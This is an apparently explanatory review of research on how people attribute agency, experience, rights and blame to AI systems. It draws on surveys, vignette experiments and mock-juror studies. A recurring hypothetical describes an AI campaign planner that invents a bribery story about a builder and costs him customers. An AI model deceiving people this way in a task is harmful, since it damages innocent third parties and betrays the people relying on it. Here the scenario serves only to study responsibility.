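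Two sets of researchers found that people readily talk about companies' intentions but not their joy, so the evidence for this pattern is good. Bruno, Huebner and Sarkissian also found it among people in Hong Kong, although the difference between groups and individuals was smaller there than among Americans. Researchers still dispute whether people are thinking about subjective experience at all when they reject talk of a company's joy. In *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, Reuter reviews several claims, including the claim that people don't think companies like Microsoft feel regret.

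### Why getting rich seems to need so little feeling

In the central survey, fewer members of the public thought that subjective experience was required for accumulating vast wealth than for helping to run a campaign. The company experiments suggest a reason. People readily say that very rich companies want, intend and decide, but they don't imagine those companies enjoying their money. Such companies are therefore familiar examples that seem to show that getting rich doesn't require feeling.

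The example shows at most that something can own a fortune without feeling anything, because people with feelings still do the company's work. A firm that got rich with no people in it would be a better counterexample to step 1, and an AI system that accumulated wealth would be roughly that kind of firm.

Companies also can't be the whole explanation, because political parties are groups too, and they win elections. Sytsma and Machery's point about behaviour may help explain the difference. Investors can succeed without smiling, crying or making eye contact, while a campaign depends on speeches and conversations in which people expect to see emotion. Someone who connects feeling with that kind of behaviour would think campaigning requires more feeling than trading, even though the item in the central survey was about strategy.

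If people are thinking of rich companies, their answers should not depend on how the AI system makes its money. If they are thinking of behaviour, more of them should say that feeling is required when the system gets rich by winning over customers one at a time than when it gets rich by trading bonds.

### Robots that see red but feel no pain

Knobe returned to the question of bodies in a Scientific American article, where he pointed to robots as a good test of whether people attribute subjective experience only to creatures with the right kind of body. Unlike a company, a robot acts as an individual, but it is not made of flesh.

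Bryce Huebner tested this in a study published in 2010. Each participant considered one of four characters: a human or a robot, with either a human brain or a computer processor for a brain. Participants rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that the character held a certain belief, such as that 2 + 2 = 4, and that it felt pain. Belief ratings did not differ significantly between the four characters. Pain ratings were significantly higher for the human with a human brain than for each of the other three characters, whose ratings did not differ significantly from one another.

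Huebner concluded that people ascribe beliefs to anything organised in the right way but are more hesitant to ascribe feelings. But participants were divided about pain. Of the 25 who judged the human with a processor, 11 agreed that it could feel pain, 8 disagreed and 6 neither agreed nor disagreed. A second group, asked about emotion instead of pain, was also divided about the robot with a processor.

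Huebner's two experiments also don't establish that a character's physical makeup matters more for judgments of pain than for judgments of belief. Showing this requires comparing the two effects directly, and that comparison was not significant in either experiment. With only about 25 people judging each character, he might have missed a real difference.

Philosophers treat seeing red and feeling pain as standard examples of subjective experience. Sytsma and Machery questioned whether ordinary people group the two together in the same way. They described a simple robot called Jimmy, with a video camera, wheels and two grasping arms, and compared it with an ordinary student called Timmy. In the version about seeing, Jimmy has to move a box of a certain colour in front of a door, and does so easily. People without philosophical training tended to say that Jimmy saw red but deny that he felt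 pain. Early results suggested that philosophers would deny both.

In *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, Sytsma and Machery (2009) propose that ordinary people link subjective experience closely to valence, meaning whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant. Pain is unpleasant, while seeing a red box is usually neutral. Sytsma now doubts this explanation and prefers one based on how people think about perception.

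The result challenges the AGENCY model, which predicts that people will be inclined to attribute pain to Jimmy because he moves and reacts. Fiala, Arico and Nichols replied that the participants had time to think, and suggested that they overruled their first impression by drawing on the common belief that robots can't feel. That explanation implies that people should also deny that Jimmy sees, yet participants said he "saw red". Fiala and his colleagues argued that most people do deny that he sees, and that participants said "saw red" only because they had no other way to report that the robot picked out the right box.

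They therefore let participants choose from several statements, including that Jimmy "detected green" and that he "saw green". Only 7 of 25 people chose "saw green" for Jimmy, compared with 16 of 28 for Timmy. Sytsma points out that something must have been wrong with the question, because only half of those who read about Timmy agreed that he had detected green, although he was a normal student who had just done so.

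When Sytsma repeated the experiment with 90 people, 42 percent said that Jimmy saw blue, the new target colour, and 67.5 percent said so of Timmy. He then changed the wording to "saw the blue box", to match the other statements, and slightly more than half of participants chose that statement for Jimmy. When ordinary people can choose other words for what a simple robot does, they seem to be about evenly split on whether it sees. This is still far from the general refusal to credit robots with minds that Fiala and his colleagues expected.

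"Seeing" may also be ambiguous, since a person might say that Jimmy saw red and mean only that his camera registered the colour. If some people had meant this and others had meant that Jimmy experienced red, their ratings should have clustered at opposite ends of the scale. Sytsma (2018) reported in *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection* that they did not. But this test would miss the ambiguity if nearly everyone meant only that the camera registered the colour.

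The dispute affects how to read the central survey, which defined subjective experience to include perception as well as feeling. The governor's planner has to take in polling data and might watch video of her opponent's speeches. A respondent who thinks that machines can see but can't suffer could say that this work requires subjective experience, meaning only perception, and so accept step 3. Another respondent might read the same definition, think mainly of pain, and say that the work requires no experience. They would disagree about the words, since both think the planner sees what it needs to and feels nothing.

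### An AI assistant called Corion

In the experiments on companies and robots, researchers asked people what minds they saw in familiar kinds of thing. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) instead varied what they told people about a single imaginary AI system, to find out whether autonomy makes people see sentience or the reverse. They define autonomy as the ability to govern oneself, which is closer to the philosophers' meaning than the engineers', and sentience as the ability to sense and feel.

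The researchers began with three pilot studies of 374 US adults in total. In the first, 124 people defined autonomy and sentience. They associated autonomy with independence, freedom, decisions and control, and sentience with feeling, thinking, awareness and consciousness. In the second, 100 people ranked the capacities that belong to each. Free will and self-control ranked among the main capacities for autonomy. For sentience, people emphasised pain, pleasure and moods, but they also included free will, self-awareness and human-like intelligence. In the third, 150 people tried out the descriptions that the researchers planned to use.

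The four main experiments had 2,702 participants and preregistered hypotheses. They were about Corion, a "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations and finds and summarises information. In Experiment 1, 254 people read seven statements and a short example that described Corion as either autonomous or not autonomous. The autonomous Corion switched itself on when a breeze cooled the room, and decided to read about wind and heat instead of doing calculations. The non-autonomous Corion was off when the breeze came and stayed off until someone needed a calculation. In Experiment 2, 256 people read that Corion either felt intense pleasure at the breeze or felt nothing.

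All participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped. They rated Corion's autonomy, sentience and general mental capacities from 0 to 100, and answered questions about AI in general. The table gives the effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

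| What participants rated | Effect of autonomy (Experiment 1) | Effect of sentience (Experiment 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Corion's autonomy | 3.20 | 1.64 |
| Corion's sentience | 1.30 | 2.91 |
| Corion's mind in general | 1.47 | 2.14 |
| Harm from AI | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| How well people should treat AI | 0.44 | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Whether fairness applies to AI | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Support for banning advanced AI | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.30 |

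Participants inferred each capacity from the other. Those who read that Corion was autonomous rated its sentience about 30 points higher, out of 100, than those who read that it was not, and those who read that it was sentient rated its autonomy about 37 points higher than those who read that it was not. Part of each difference may come from telling people that Corion lacked the capacity. For example, reading that it can't even switch itself on may make it seem like a simple device.

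The breeze also complicates the result, because a machine that switches itself on when the room cools must have sensed the change, and one of the sentience questions was about perceiving with the senses. The 30-point rise may therefore partly mean that people thought Corion could detect temperature.

In Experiment 3, 741 people read about both capacities, with Corion described as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Experiment 4 repeated this with 1,451 people and left out the words "autonomy" and "sentience", in case the labels had influenced the answers. The inferences became much weaker. The effect of sentience on perceived autonomy fell from 1.64 to about 0.4 in both experiments, and the effect of autonomy on perceived sentience fell from 1.30 to about 0.25. The approximate figures are calculated from the published test statistics.

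The likely reason is that participants in the first two experiments had to guess about the capacity that the description left out, and in the last two they did not. When they read that Corion could act for itself but felt nothing, most people evidently accepted it. But autonomy still raised perceived sentience slightly, and the increase did not differ reliably between people who read that Corion had feelings and people who read that it had none. People seem to make the inference by default and largely give it up when they get better information.

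In every comparison, sentience changed perceived autonomy more than autonomy changed perceived sentience. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that thinking of something as sentient leads people to think of it as autonomous too. Their second pilot study supports this, since people listed free will as part of sentience but didn't emphasize feelings as much when they ranked the capacities for autonomy. In the central survey, too, more of the public said that sentience requires free will than that agency requires subjective experience.

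On average across all outcomes and experiments, sentience had a larger effect (0.90) than autonomy (0.70). Part of this difference comes from the measure of mind in general, which included questions about feelings as well as thinking, so describing an AI as having feelings was bound to raise it.

Threat was the exception. Pauketat and colleagues conclude that autonomy makes people see AI as more threatening than sentience does, but only their last two experiments support this. In the first two, the effects on perceived harm were 0.28 for autonomy and 0.32 for sentience. In the last two, autonomy raised perceived harm and sentience had no significant effect, but the effects of autonomy were small, at roughly 0.24 in Experiment 3 and 0.11 in Experiment 4 (calculated as before). Pauketat and colleagues think sentience seemed threatening in Experiment 2 because participants assumed that a sentient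 Corion would also be autonomous. When the description separately specified whether Corion was autonomous, sentience alone no longer worried participants. Exploratory analyses of Experiment 4 fit this explanation.

Sentience raised support for banning advanced AI in Experiment 2, lowered it in Experiment 3 and made no difference in Experiment 4, while autonomy never had a significant effect. People may not see one imaginary assistant as a reason to ban a technology.

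The experiments have the usual limits of vignettes, the short written descriptions used in place of real encounters. Participants spent only a few minutes reading about a fictional character. As Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge, an AI system that feels but has no autonomy is hard to imagine, so some participants may not have pictured the system described. The researchers also told participants what Corion could feel, but nobody can tell a campaign manager with the same authority what her planner can feel. She has to judge from what it does, and she may not believe its developer's claims that it can or can't feel.

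Corion's competence also never varied. It did the same office work in every version, never better than a skilled human. The experiments therefore show how people infer feeling from autonomy, but not whether they would also infer it from an election victory or a fortune.

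## Responsibility and rights for AI systems seen as agents

Suppose the governor's AI planner invents a story that a local builder bribed her opponent, and the builder loses half his customers. Someone has to decide who is to blame and who should compensate him. If her staff then want to delete the planner, someone might also ask whether deleting it would wrong it. According to one psychological theory, people who blame the planner will find it harder to see it as something that can be wronged.

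### Moral typecasting

People usually think of a moral act as something one party does to another, such as a thief robbing a shopkeeper. In *Moral Typecasting*, Gray and Wegner (2009) propose that once people see someone as a moral agent, like the thief, they find it hard to see that person as a moral patient, like the shopkeeper, even on another occasion. If so, a known wrongdoer or hero would seem less sensitive to pain, and a known victim would seem less to blame for what she does.

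In one of their seven studies, 69 people read that Sam pushed a tray of glasses off a table and a shard cut Roger's leg. Pictures showed each of them as either 5 or 25 years old. Participants held Sam less responsible when he was shown as a child, and thought Roger felt more pain when he was shown as a child. The result fits the theory, but people may simply believe that children understand less and hurt more. Another finding, that people were willing to inflict more pain on those who do good than on those who do nothing, is harder to explain without typecasting.

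Adults scored high on both agency and experience in the 2007 mind survey, which seems to conflict with typecasting theory. Gray and Wegner reply that the same scores can also be described by how much mind something has overall and how far its mind leans towards agency or experience, and that typecasting concerns this leaning.

In the 26-entity study, people saw little mind in AI systems, and more agency than experience. Typecasting predicts that people will blame such systems more readily than they protect them, and that blaming a system will make it seem even less able to suffer. It doesn't predict heavy blame, because the agency scores were low too. Gray and Wegner also distinguish moral agency from a general ability to get things done, so typecasting may apply to an AI planner that spreads a lie but not to one that is only good at buying airtime.

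People are more likely to support protecting AI systems that have subjective experience. Dreksler and colleagues asked whether society should protect the welfare of various groups for their own sake. Among the public, 22 percent agreed for AI systems without subjective experience and 43 percent for AI systems with it. Among AI researchers, the figures were 12 and 46 percent. But 91 percent of the public and 91 percent of researchers would protect animals, so people care about more than subjective experience.

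The idea that seeing agency in AI makes people less protective of it has less support. *Features of moral consideration for artificial intelligences* reports an experiment that varied the features of AI systems along two dimensions of humanness. Both dimensions increased moral consideration, including "uniquely human" qualities, which overlap with agency. Similarly, people who read that the imaginary assistant Corion was autonomous said that AI deserves better treatment.

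Six studies of how people judge other people, reported in *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents*, also challenge the theory. Participants saw less agency in people who had done harm, whereas typecasting predicts they would see more. They also gave these people less moral standing, partly because they saw less agency in them. If people judge machines the same way, the planner would lose protection because its lie would make it seem less of an agent. *Breaking Out of Moral Typecasting* (2012) questions Gray and Wegner's data and argues that not all of morality involves one party doing something to another. For example, many people condemn breaking a promise to someone who has died, although the dead person cannot suffer from it.

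### What people would demand of an AI system that feels

In the central survey, Dreksler and colleagues asked respondents to assume they were confident that an AI system had subjective experience, and say how much they agreed with nine statements about its treatment. About 340 members of the public and 230 AI researchers answered. The table covers eight of the statements.

| What the system should have | Public, agree | AI researchers, agree |
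|---|---|---|
| A responsibility to treat all other beings well | 85% | 81% |
| Accountability for its actions | 77% | 74% |
| Care and protection like a pet's | 55% | 48% |
| "Computing rights", such as updates and access to energy | 49% | 35% |
| The same respect and treatment as other people | 49% | 43% |
| Legal protection from harm and mistreatment | 48% | 57% |
| Some civil and political rights, such as free expression, citizenship, contracts and voting | 36% | 29% |
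| Autonomy to act freely and not be under others' control | 33% | 29% |

The ninth statement was that people should expect the system to behave with integrity, honesty and fairness. Seventy-one percent of researchers agreed, and the public agreed more strongly on average (1.27, against 0.96 for researchers, on a scale from −2 to 2).

The public and AI researchers both put duties first, protection in the middle, and freedom and political rights last. According to typecasting, people should blame a system less if they know it can suffer, but about three quarters of each group would hold such a system accountable. The survey didn't include the same questions about a system without feelings, so the share might have been even higher for one.

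Most respondents thought the situation these answers describe was still hypothetical. Half of the public would need to be at least 67 percent confident that a system has subjective experience before giving it any moral consideration. Most of them were far less confident than that about any system in 2024.

### Accountability without autonomy

Fifty-one percent of the public and 57 percent of researchers disagreed that the system should have autonomy, while 77 percent of the public and 74 percent of researchers wanted it to be accountable. Between 28 and 51 percent of the public and between 31 and 57 percent of researchers must therefore hold both views.

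Some people would find this combination incoherent. If the campaign manager controls everything the planner does, the planner could not have refused to spread the lie, and blaming it makes no more sense than blaming the printer that produced the leaflets. The person with the power to stop the act should answer for it. Accountability also usually involves a penalty, and a system with no money cannot pay a fine or compensate the builder. Deleting it would be a penalty only if it had something to lose. The system in the survey has feelings, so it might well, but then the arrangement begins to look unjust in the way American slave codes were, which punished enslaved people for crimes while denying them almost every right.

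However, people are often held responsible for what they do under someone else's authority. A nurse follows a doctor's instructions but is still to blame if she falsifies a patient's chart. A 16-year-old can't vote, and his parents can set his curfew, but a court can convict him of theft. Supervised people are responsible if they could have acted differently. If the manager told the planner only to win votes, and it chose to lie when it could have won them honestly, its position resembles the nurse's.

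Fifty-nine percent of the public and 46 percent of researchers agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without it. Someone who fears such a system has good practical reason to keep it under control and to demand that it behave well.

A respondent can oppose giving an AI system freedom and still think that it chose to lie, as long as the system has some choice within its instructions. The survey item on autonomy was about how much freedom a system should have, not whether it can make choices. The two views are hard to combine if the system only carries out orders, and the survey didn't describe how much choice the system had.

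Respondents may also have understood "accountable" differently. One may have imagined blaming the planner, another making it pay compensation, and a third investigating what it did and retraining it. For the third, people hold the system accountable by controlling it. We therefore can't conclude that 77 percent of the public would blame an AI system for a particular harm.

### Property, contracts and lawsuits

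One argument for letting machines hold property is that they could then at least pay for the damage they do. This argument became more prominent in 2017, when a draft report in the European Parliament suggested giving advanced robots the status of "electronic persons". Critics replied that people might use such machines to avoid their own liability.

In *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020) asked 1,270 US users of the task website Amazon Mechanical Turk about 11 possible rights for future AI systems and robots. Participants rated statements about each right from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They then spent about a minute and a half reading one of four sets of cards about who can hold rights, and rated the 11 rights again. The table gives average ratings for seven of the rights.

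| Right | Before the cards | After the cards |
|---|---|---|
| Holding assets | −0.98 | −0.66 |
| Entering contracts | −0.86 | −0.57 |
| Suing and being sued | −0.83 | −0.55 |
| Having a nationality | −0.81 | −0.51 |
| Receiving pay | −0.80 | −0.51 |
| Freedom of speech | −0.39 | −0.18 |
| Protection from cruel treatment | 0.17 | 0.21 |

Participants opposed 10 of the 11 rights, most strongly the right to hold assets. They supported only protection from cruelty, although they were not told that the machines could feel. Perhaps some of them thought, as some scholars do, that people who are cruel to robots may become cruel to other people.

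The most effective cards gave examples of non-humans that already have legal rights, such as corporations and New Zealand's Whanganui River. They raised the average for holding assets by 0.55 and for contracts by 0.58. Lima and colleagues acknowledge that the cards were mostly favourable to extending rights. No group answered twice without reading any cards, so some of the change could come from simply answering twice. That probably doesn't explain most of it, because cards about the history of rights for women, enslaved people and children raised the average across all 11 rights by only 0.13, compared with 0.41 for the cards about non-humans.

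Wording also affected the answers, as participants were more willing to accept that robots can be parties to valid contracts than that robots should have a right to make contracts. Describing the machines as fully autonomous made people slightly more favourable to rights in general, which again doesn't fit the idea that seeing agency in machines makes people less willing to grant them rights.

In *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, Martínez and Winter (2021) asked 1,061 US adults about nine groups, including AI capable of pleasure and pain. Thirty-three percent accepted or leaned towards the view that sentient AI includes at least some "persons" whom the law should protect, and 35 percent thought it should be able to bring a lawsuit in at least some cases. Both figures were the lowest for any group, compared with 54 and 67 percent for corporations.

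When asked how much the law should protect sentient AI, the same people gave an average of 50 out of 100, compared with 48 for corporations. They don't seem to grant corporations legal powers out of concern for the corporations' welfare. A company needs to sue and sign contracts to do business, and respondents may see no such need for a machine whose owner can do these things. Martínez and Winter conclude that ordinary people don't think a capacity for pleasure and pain is enough for legal status.

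These results predate ChatGPT, but support for civil and political rights was similarly low in the central survey in 2024. The survey item on these rights combined contracts and voting, so a respondent who would let an AI system sign a lease but not vote could not express that view.

### Who owns the money an AI system makes

None of these surveys covered who owns a fortune that an AI system has accumulated. Participants in the study by Lima and colleagues rejected the idea that machines should hold assets or be paid, so most of them would presumably give the money to a person or company. But the investor who supplied the starting capital, the user who set the goal, and the company that built the system may each have a claim.

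Few people would probably conclude that the trading program owns the profits it keeps to pay for its own computers, even if it has a motive of its own. A thief also has motives, and we still return what he took. People might be more sympathetic if the program had started without anyone's capital and earned its first dollar by selling something it made. Lima and colleagues found much less opposition to machines holding copyright (−0.39) than to machines holding assets, so people may feel that a machine has some claim to what it creates.

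Whether an AI system can own property affects who can be held accountable for the harm it does. Suppose a program accumulates $10 million and then ruins an investor through a false report. A rule that the program can own nothing protects its human owner's claim to the money, but it also means the ruined investor has to find a person or company to pay him.

### How mock jurors divide the fault

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how people deal with this problem by asking 199 US adults, recruited through Prolific, to act as jurors. Participants first learned that legal fault is, roughly, a lack of reasonable care that contributed to a foreseeable harm. Each then judged two of four cases involving generative AI: a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and the loss of business data. They divided 100 percent of the fault between the victim, the user, the company running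 the AI system and the system itself. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked participants to divide the fault again among the other three.

Among the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check in both cases, 36 percent gave the AI system some fault in at least one case. Participants assigned it fault much more often when the company had also helped to cause the harm. They did so in about 40 percent of judgements on the manuscript and 37 percent on the lost data, compared with 16 percent on the kidnapping and 10 percent on the weight-loss plan. The share of fault varied widely. One participant gave the system 2 percent, and in two judgements it received all the fault.

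Some participants who blamed the system saw it as independent. One participant gave it 65 percent of the fault for deleting data without checking with anyone, and thought the company deserved no separate blame. Another saw the system as under the company's control, noting that it could delete files only because the company's settings allowed it to, but still gave it 35 percent of the fault.

The mock jurors' 36 percent is much lower than the 77 percent of the public who would hold an AI system accountable in the central survey. Survey respondents were asked about a system with feelings, while the jurors judged ordinary AI products. Respondents could also hold the system accountable without reducing anyone else's responsibility, whereas any fault jurors assigned to the system reduced the share assigned to others.

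Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether blame is correlated with perceived mind. At the end of the study, participants rated the agency and experience of the AI systems they use every day, on questions adapted from the 26-entity study. The amount of fault they assigned to the AI system was only weakly correlated with perceived agency (0.12) and experience (0.11), and both results could be due to chance. Typecasting predicts a positive correlation with agency but gives no reason to expect one with experience.

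This is a weak test of the theory, because participants rated the AI they use and not the system in the case. Someone may see little agency in the chatbot that writes her emails but a good deal in a program that deletes a company's files. Two thirds of participants also gave the lowest possible score for both pain and pleasure, which left little variation to correlate with their verdicts. Still, the results make it unlikely that people's general view of AI is strongly linked to their verdicts. To test typecasting directly, researchers would need to vary how much agency the system in the case appears to have.

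When participants could no longer blame the AI system, its share had to go elsewhere. Three of them had divided the fault for the leaked manuscript in exactly the same way, but made different choices the second time:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First division, all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second division, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second division, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
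| Second division, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A moved the system's whole share to the company. Participant B kept the other three shares in the same proportions as before, so the victim's new share is 10 divided by 85, or about 12 percent. Participant C blamed the company less than before and blamed the victim and user more.

Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for cases where the AI system's share of the blame goes to the victim or the user. By participant A's standard, that the company should take the whole share, leakage occurred in 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the system (73 percent). By participant B's standard, that each party's share should grow in proportion, it occurred in 26 of 95 (27 percent). The second figure is better evidence that people shift blame towards victims and users, because it doesn't assume that the company should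 take everything. But some participants may have just changed their minds, which can't be ruled out because no group divided the blame a second time with the AI system still available.

Leakage can cost a victim money. Under a common American rule, courts reduce compensation by the victim's own share of the fault. If the builder in the campaign case lost $100,000, a juror who reasoned like participant A would leave him with $90,000, and one who reasoned like participant C with $75,000. In a final round, Nguyen and colleagues taught participants such rules and showed them what their percentages meant in dollars. Participants rarely changed their verdicts enough to move a party across a threshold where the payment would jump.

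The law could prevent leakage by treating an AI system either like an employee, whose share of the fault passes to the employer, or as a product. Nguyen and colleagues note that the European Union will apply strict liability, which does not require proof of negligence, to AI products released from 9 December 2026. Either approach would suit people who think that a machine can't own anything, because a company that keeps the profits from a trading program would also pay when the program does harm.

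## Whether people mean their answers literally

A driver who says her phone thinks she is in Leeds means that it has the wrong location, not that it has thoughts. When a campaign manager says that an AI planner wants to win the election, she may be speaking in the same way, or she may believe that the planner really has a desire to win. Survey answers have the same ambiguity. If she rates the planner 60 out of 100 for having its own motivations, researchers can't tell from the rating alone whether she believes it has any.

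### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of why such talk is useful. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts from the thing's physical state and the laws of nature, which for the planner would mean tracing currents through many chips. Someone who takes the design stance assumes it works as designed. A staff member who knows that the software reviews its budget every Monday can predict a change that day without knowing any physics.

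Someone who takes the intentional stance toward a system treats it as a rational agent. The online essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes Dennett's method, which is to work out what beliefs and desires the agent ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and then predict that it will act on them. A strategist for the rival candidate can do this without seeing the planner's code. She supposes that it wants its candidate to win and that it believes, from the polls, that the race is close in two suburban counties, so she predicts that it will move advertising money there from counties where its candidate is far ahead. If it buys airtime in another state instead, she will probably stop asking what it wants and suspect a fault, which means returning to the design stance.

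Dennett thought that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts well is a believer in the full sense of the word, and that its beliefs and desires are more than a convenient fiction. He imagined Martians clever enough to predict human behaviour from physics alone. As Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* explains, Martians who never treated us as having beliefs and desires would still miss objective patterns in our behaviour that are visible only from the intentional stance. On this view, "the AI wants to win the election" can be plainly true, provided the planner keeps finding new ways to win when the old ones are blocked.

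A critic might object that a hiker can predict a river quite well by supposing it wants to reach the sea. Dennett could answer that the supposition adds nothing, because anyone who knows that water runs downhill can make the same prediction. The planner is a harder case because the rival strategist has no simpler method that predicts it as well.

None of this involves feeling. A chess player can predict a program's moves by supposing that it wants to trap her queen, even if the program feels nothing when it loses. So a person can mean "wants" literally, as Dennett did, and still think that the planner has no experience. We could find out what the campaign manager means by asking her whether a defeat would disappoint the planner. If she says it wouldn't, she was probably talking about its strategy.

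Researchers have often argued that people attribute mental states to robots without taking a position on whether those states are real. Datteri (2025) doubts that people can do this. He defines attributing a desire to a robot as believing that the robot has one. By that definition, someone who says a robot "wants to win" but doesn't believe it has that desire has not attributed a desire to it. The dispute is partly about how to use the word "attribute", but it also means that researchers who collect such statements or ratings cannot assume that they express beliefs.

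### Realists, anti-realists and agnostics about robots

Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026), in *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, asked people directly whether they think robots really have thoughts and intentions. Their pilot study used a convenience sample of Swedish speakers aged 18 to 60, with a median age of 27. After excluding one person who failed a control question, they had 66 participants. Each chose the statement that best matched their view: that today's robots have thoughts and intentions (realist), that they lack genuine thoughts and intentions (anti-realist), or that the participant doesn't know (agnostic). They then chose between similar statements about whether robots, including future ones, can have thoughts and intentions.

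| Stance | Today's robots | Robots in principle |
|---|---|---|
| Realist | 3 (5%) | 12 (18%) |
| Agnostic | 16 (24%) | 20 (30%) |
| Anti-realist | 47 (71%) | 34 (52%) |

The fall in anti-realism and the rise in realism were both statistically significant. However, the word "genuine" appeared only in the anti-realist statement about today's robots. This may explain part of the difference, because someone who thinks that robots have thoughts of a sort could agree that today's robots lack genuine ones but reject the claim that robots cannot have thoughts.

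Anti-realists mostly said that robots follow programs, or that they lack biology or consciousness. Several accepted that a robot can simulate thinking. People with this view could easily say that a planner "wants" to win as shorthand. The realists about today's robots said the answer depends on how thinking is defined, so even they may not have believed that robots have an inner life.

Participants then rated 15 claims meant to make them reflect, such as that insects can think and that thinking requires a nervous system. When they again answered the question about robots in principle, 60 of the 66 kept their earlier answer: 31 of 34 anti-realists, 19 of 20 agnostics and 10 of 12 realists.

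Thellman and colleagues use this stability to ask whether the answers express beliefs or acceptances, a distinction they take from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. A belief is an involuntary feeling that something is true. Accepting something means deciding to treat it as true for some purpose, as a defence lawyer does with her client's innocence. In theory, people revise acceptances more readily than beliefs, so the researchers tentatively read the stable answers as beliefs. The evidence for this is thin, because the 15 claims gave participants no new information that might justify a change, and people who have just answered a question may simply want to be consistent. The researchers did not check whether participants would answer the same way a month later. Dreksler and colleagues warn that answers about AI and subjective experience may be unstable because most people have thought little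 about the subject.

The pilot is too small and local to show how common each stance is in any population. It also covered thoughts and intentions, which the researchers chose partly to exclude feelings, so it provides little evidence about perceived experience. But about a quarter of participants didn't know whether today's robots have thoughts, which suggests that not everyone who talks about robot minds is knowingly using a figure of speech.

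### How people write about AI companions

Questionnaires capture what people say when they stop to think. Someone who talks to an AI companion every evening may respond to it as though it had a mind but tell a researcher that it doesn't, perhaps because that answer seems more sensible. Partly for this reason, Banks and Li (2026), in *Lexical Indicators of Mind Perception in Human-AI Companionship*, studied what people write to one another. They collected discussions of companionship from Reddit forums about AI and examined which words suggesting agency or experience appeared alongside which topics. They took some of the words from earlier research and others from the posts themselves.

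The posts showed signs of mind perception, but only a few words were reasonable markers of it. Some of these words were linked to critical discussions of whether an AI companion is authentic, and to speculation about philosophy and ethics. A person arguing about authenticity may be doubting the companion's mind, so word counts are better evidence of what people are discussing than of what they have concluded. For example, "She feels sad when I leave" and "she can't feel anything" both contain a word about experience.

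The results also depend on whose writing is studied. *Simulated selves* finds that students generally kept an analytical distance from AI, while Reddit users often described it as a partner with emotional depth, especially when they felt vulnerable. Posts on companion forums therefore can't represent how most people talk about AI.

Jaime Banks also ran a small experiment with another co-author, Li, reported in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026). They recruited 46 people at places such as community fairs, shopping venues and a museum. Half read that a Replika companion called Jackie had a deep mind and emotions, and half read that it had neither. Everyone then chatted with Jackie for 15 minutes.

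Before the chat, participants rated AI in general at an average of 2.3 for capacity for experience, on a scale from 1 to 7, and afterwards they gave Jackie the same average. Yet 18 of the 46 agreed that "warm, empathetic entity" described Jackie, either alone or alongside a description of it as a sophisticated program. They included 12 of the 23 people who had read that Jackie had a mind and 6 of the 23 who had read that it did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the 18 may have believed that Jackie felt something, while others probably meant only that it came across as warm.

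Researchers can also look for evidence of people's beliefs in their behaviour. In a study in preparation, Metzgar, a psychology researcher at Princeton, had 23 people each hold 40 spoken conversations in a scanner with partners labelled as human or AI. All the partners were AI systems with the same instructions, so if participants speak differently to the "humans", the label is probably the cause. Such a result would not show whether participants think the "AI" partners have no mind or a different kind of mind.

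### Moments when an AI seems conscious

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) runs Global Dialogues, a series of surveys with participants from more than 70 countries. CIP's *People are starting to believe that AI is conscious* reports that 36.3 percent of participants had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. Zarinah Agnew, CIP's research director, reports that there were 1,023 respondents and that 63.7 percent had never felt this way.

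That feeling is not a considered belief. A person could answer "yes" because a chatbot summed up her worries well one evening, whatever she thought the next morning. Because the question uses "or", people who felt understood but never thought the system was conscious could also answer "yes". Something can also seem true to people who know it is false, just as two equal lines in a familiar optical illusion still look unequal to someone who has just measured them.

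Participants' explanations suggest that many meant something modest. When CIP asked what the AI had said or done to give this impression, 49 people agreed with an answer about its tone slowly changing, 45 with one about getting the feedback they expected, and 38 with one about it selecting the tasks they needed. The last two answers could describe any competent assistant.

Even so, CIP's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* restates the 36 percent finding as one in three people believing that their AI had shown consciousness. The survey question doesn't support that wording. In the 2024 AIMS survey, which asked for a judgement, only 17 percent of US adults said that sentient AI exists. The surveys covered different populations, so the gap between 36 and 17 percent doesn't measure how many people have the feeling without the belief, but it is a reason not to treat the figures as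 interchangeable.

The feeling may still matter in practice, because people can confide in a system without believing that it cares. In the same research, 27.6 percent of people said they would rely on effective emotional support from AI even if they knew it wasn't "genuine".

Participants may also be wrong about what would persuade them that an AI is conscious. Fifty-eight percent said spontaneous, curious questions would be a convincing sign, 54 percent said the same of learning over time, and about half said it of an AI discussing its own goals or intentions. Only 36.5 percent said statements of empathy would convince them, but 39 people agreed that an AI saying it understood human feelings had given them the impression that it was conscious. CIP concludes that what people say they respond to does not reliably predict when they attribute consciousness. This weakens any study that relies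 on people to explain their own judgements.

The regional results may also come from very small groups, since about 1,000 participants were spread over 70 countries, an average of fewer than 15 per country. Between 93 and 100 percent of participants in Arabic-speaking regions agreed with a statement that AI is a machine without consciousness, compared with 19 to 22 percent in Southern Europe. That difference is still large enough that it would be unwise to assume surveys of Americans show what people in general think.

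### Scales and forced choices

Jacobs found that people preferred human-made art to AI-generated art more strongly when they had to choose between the two than when they rated them on a numerical scale. If 100 people each rate a human's painting at 61 and an AI system's at 60, the average gap is only one point, but all 100 would pick the human's painting in a forced choice. The same arithmetic applies to judgments about minds.

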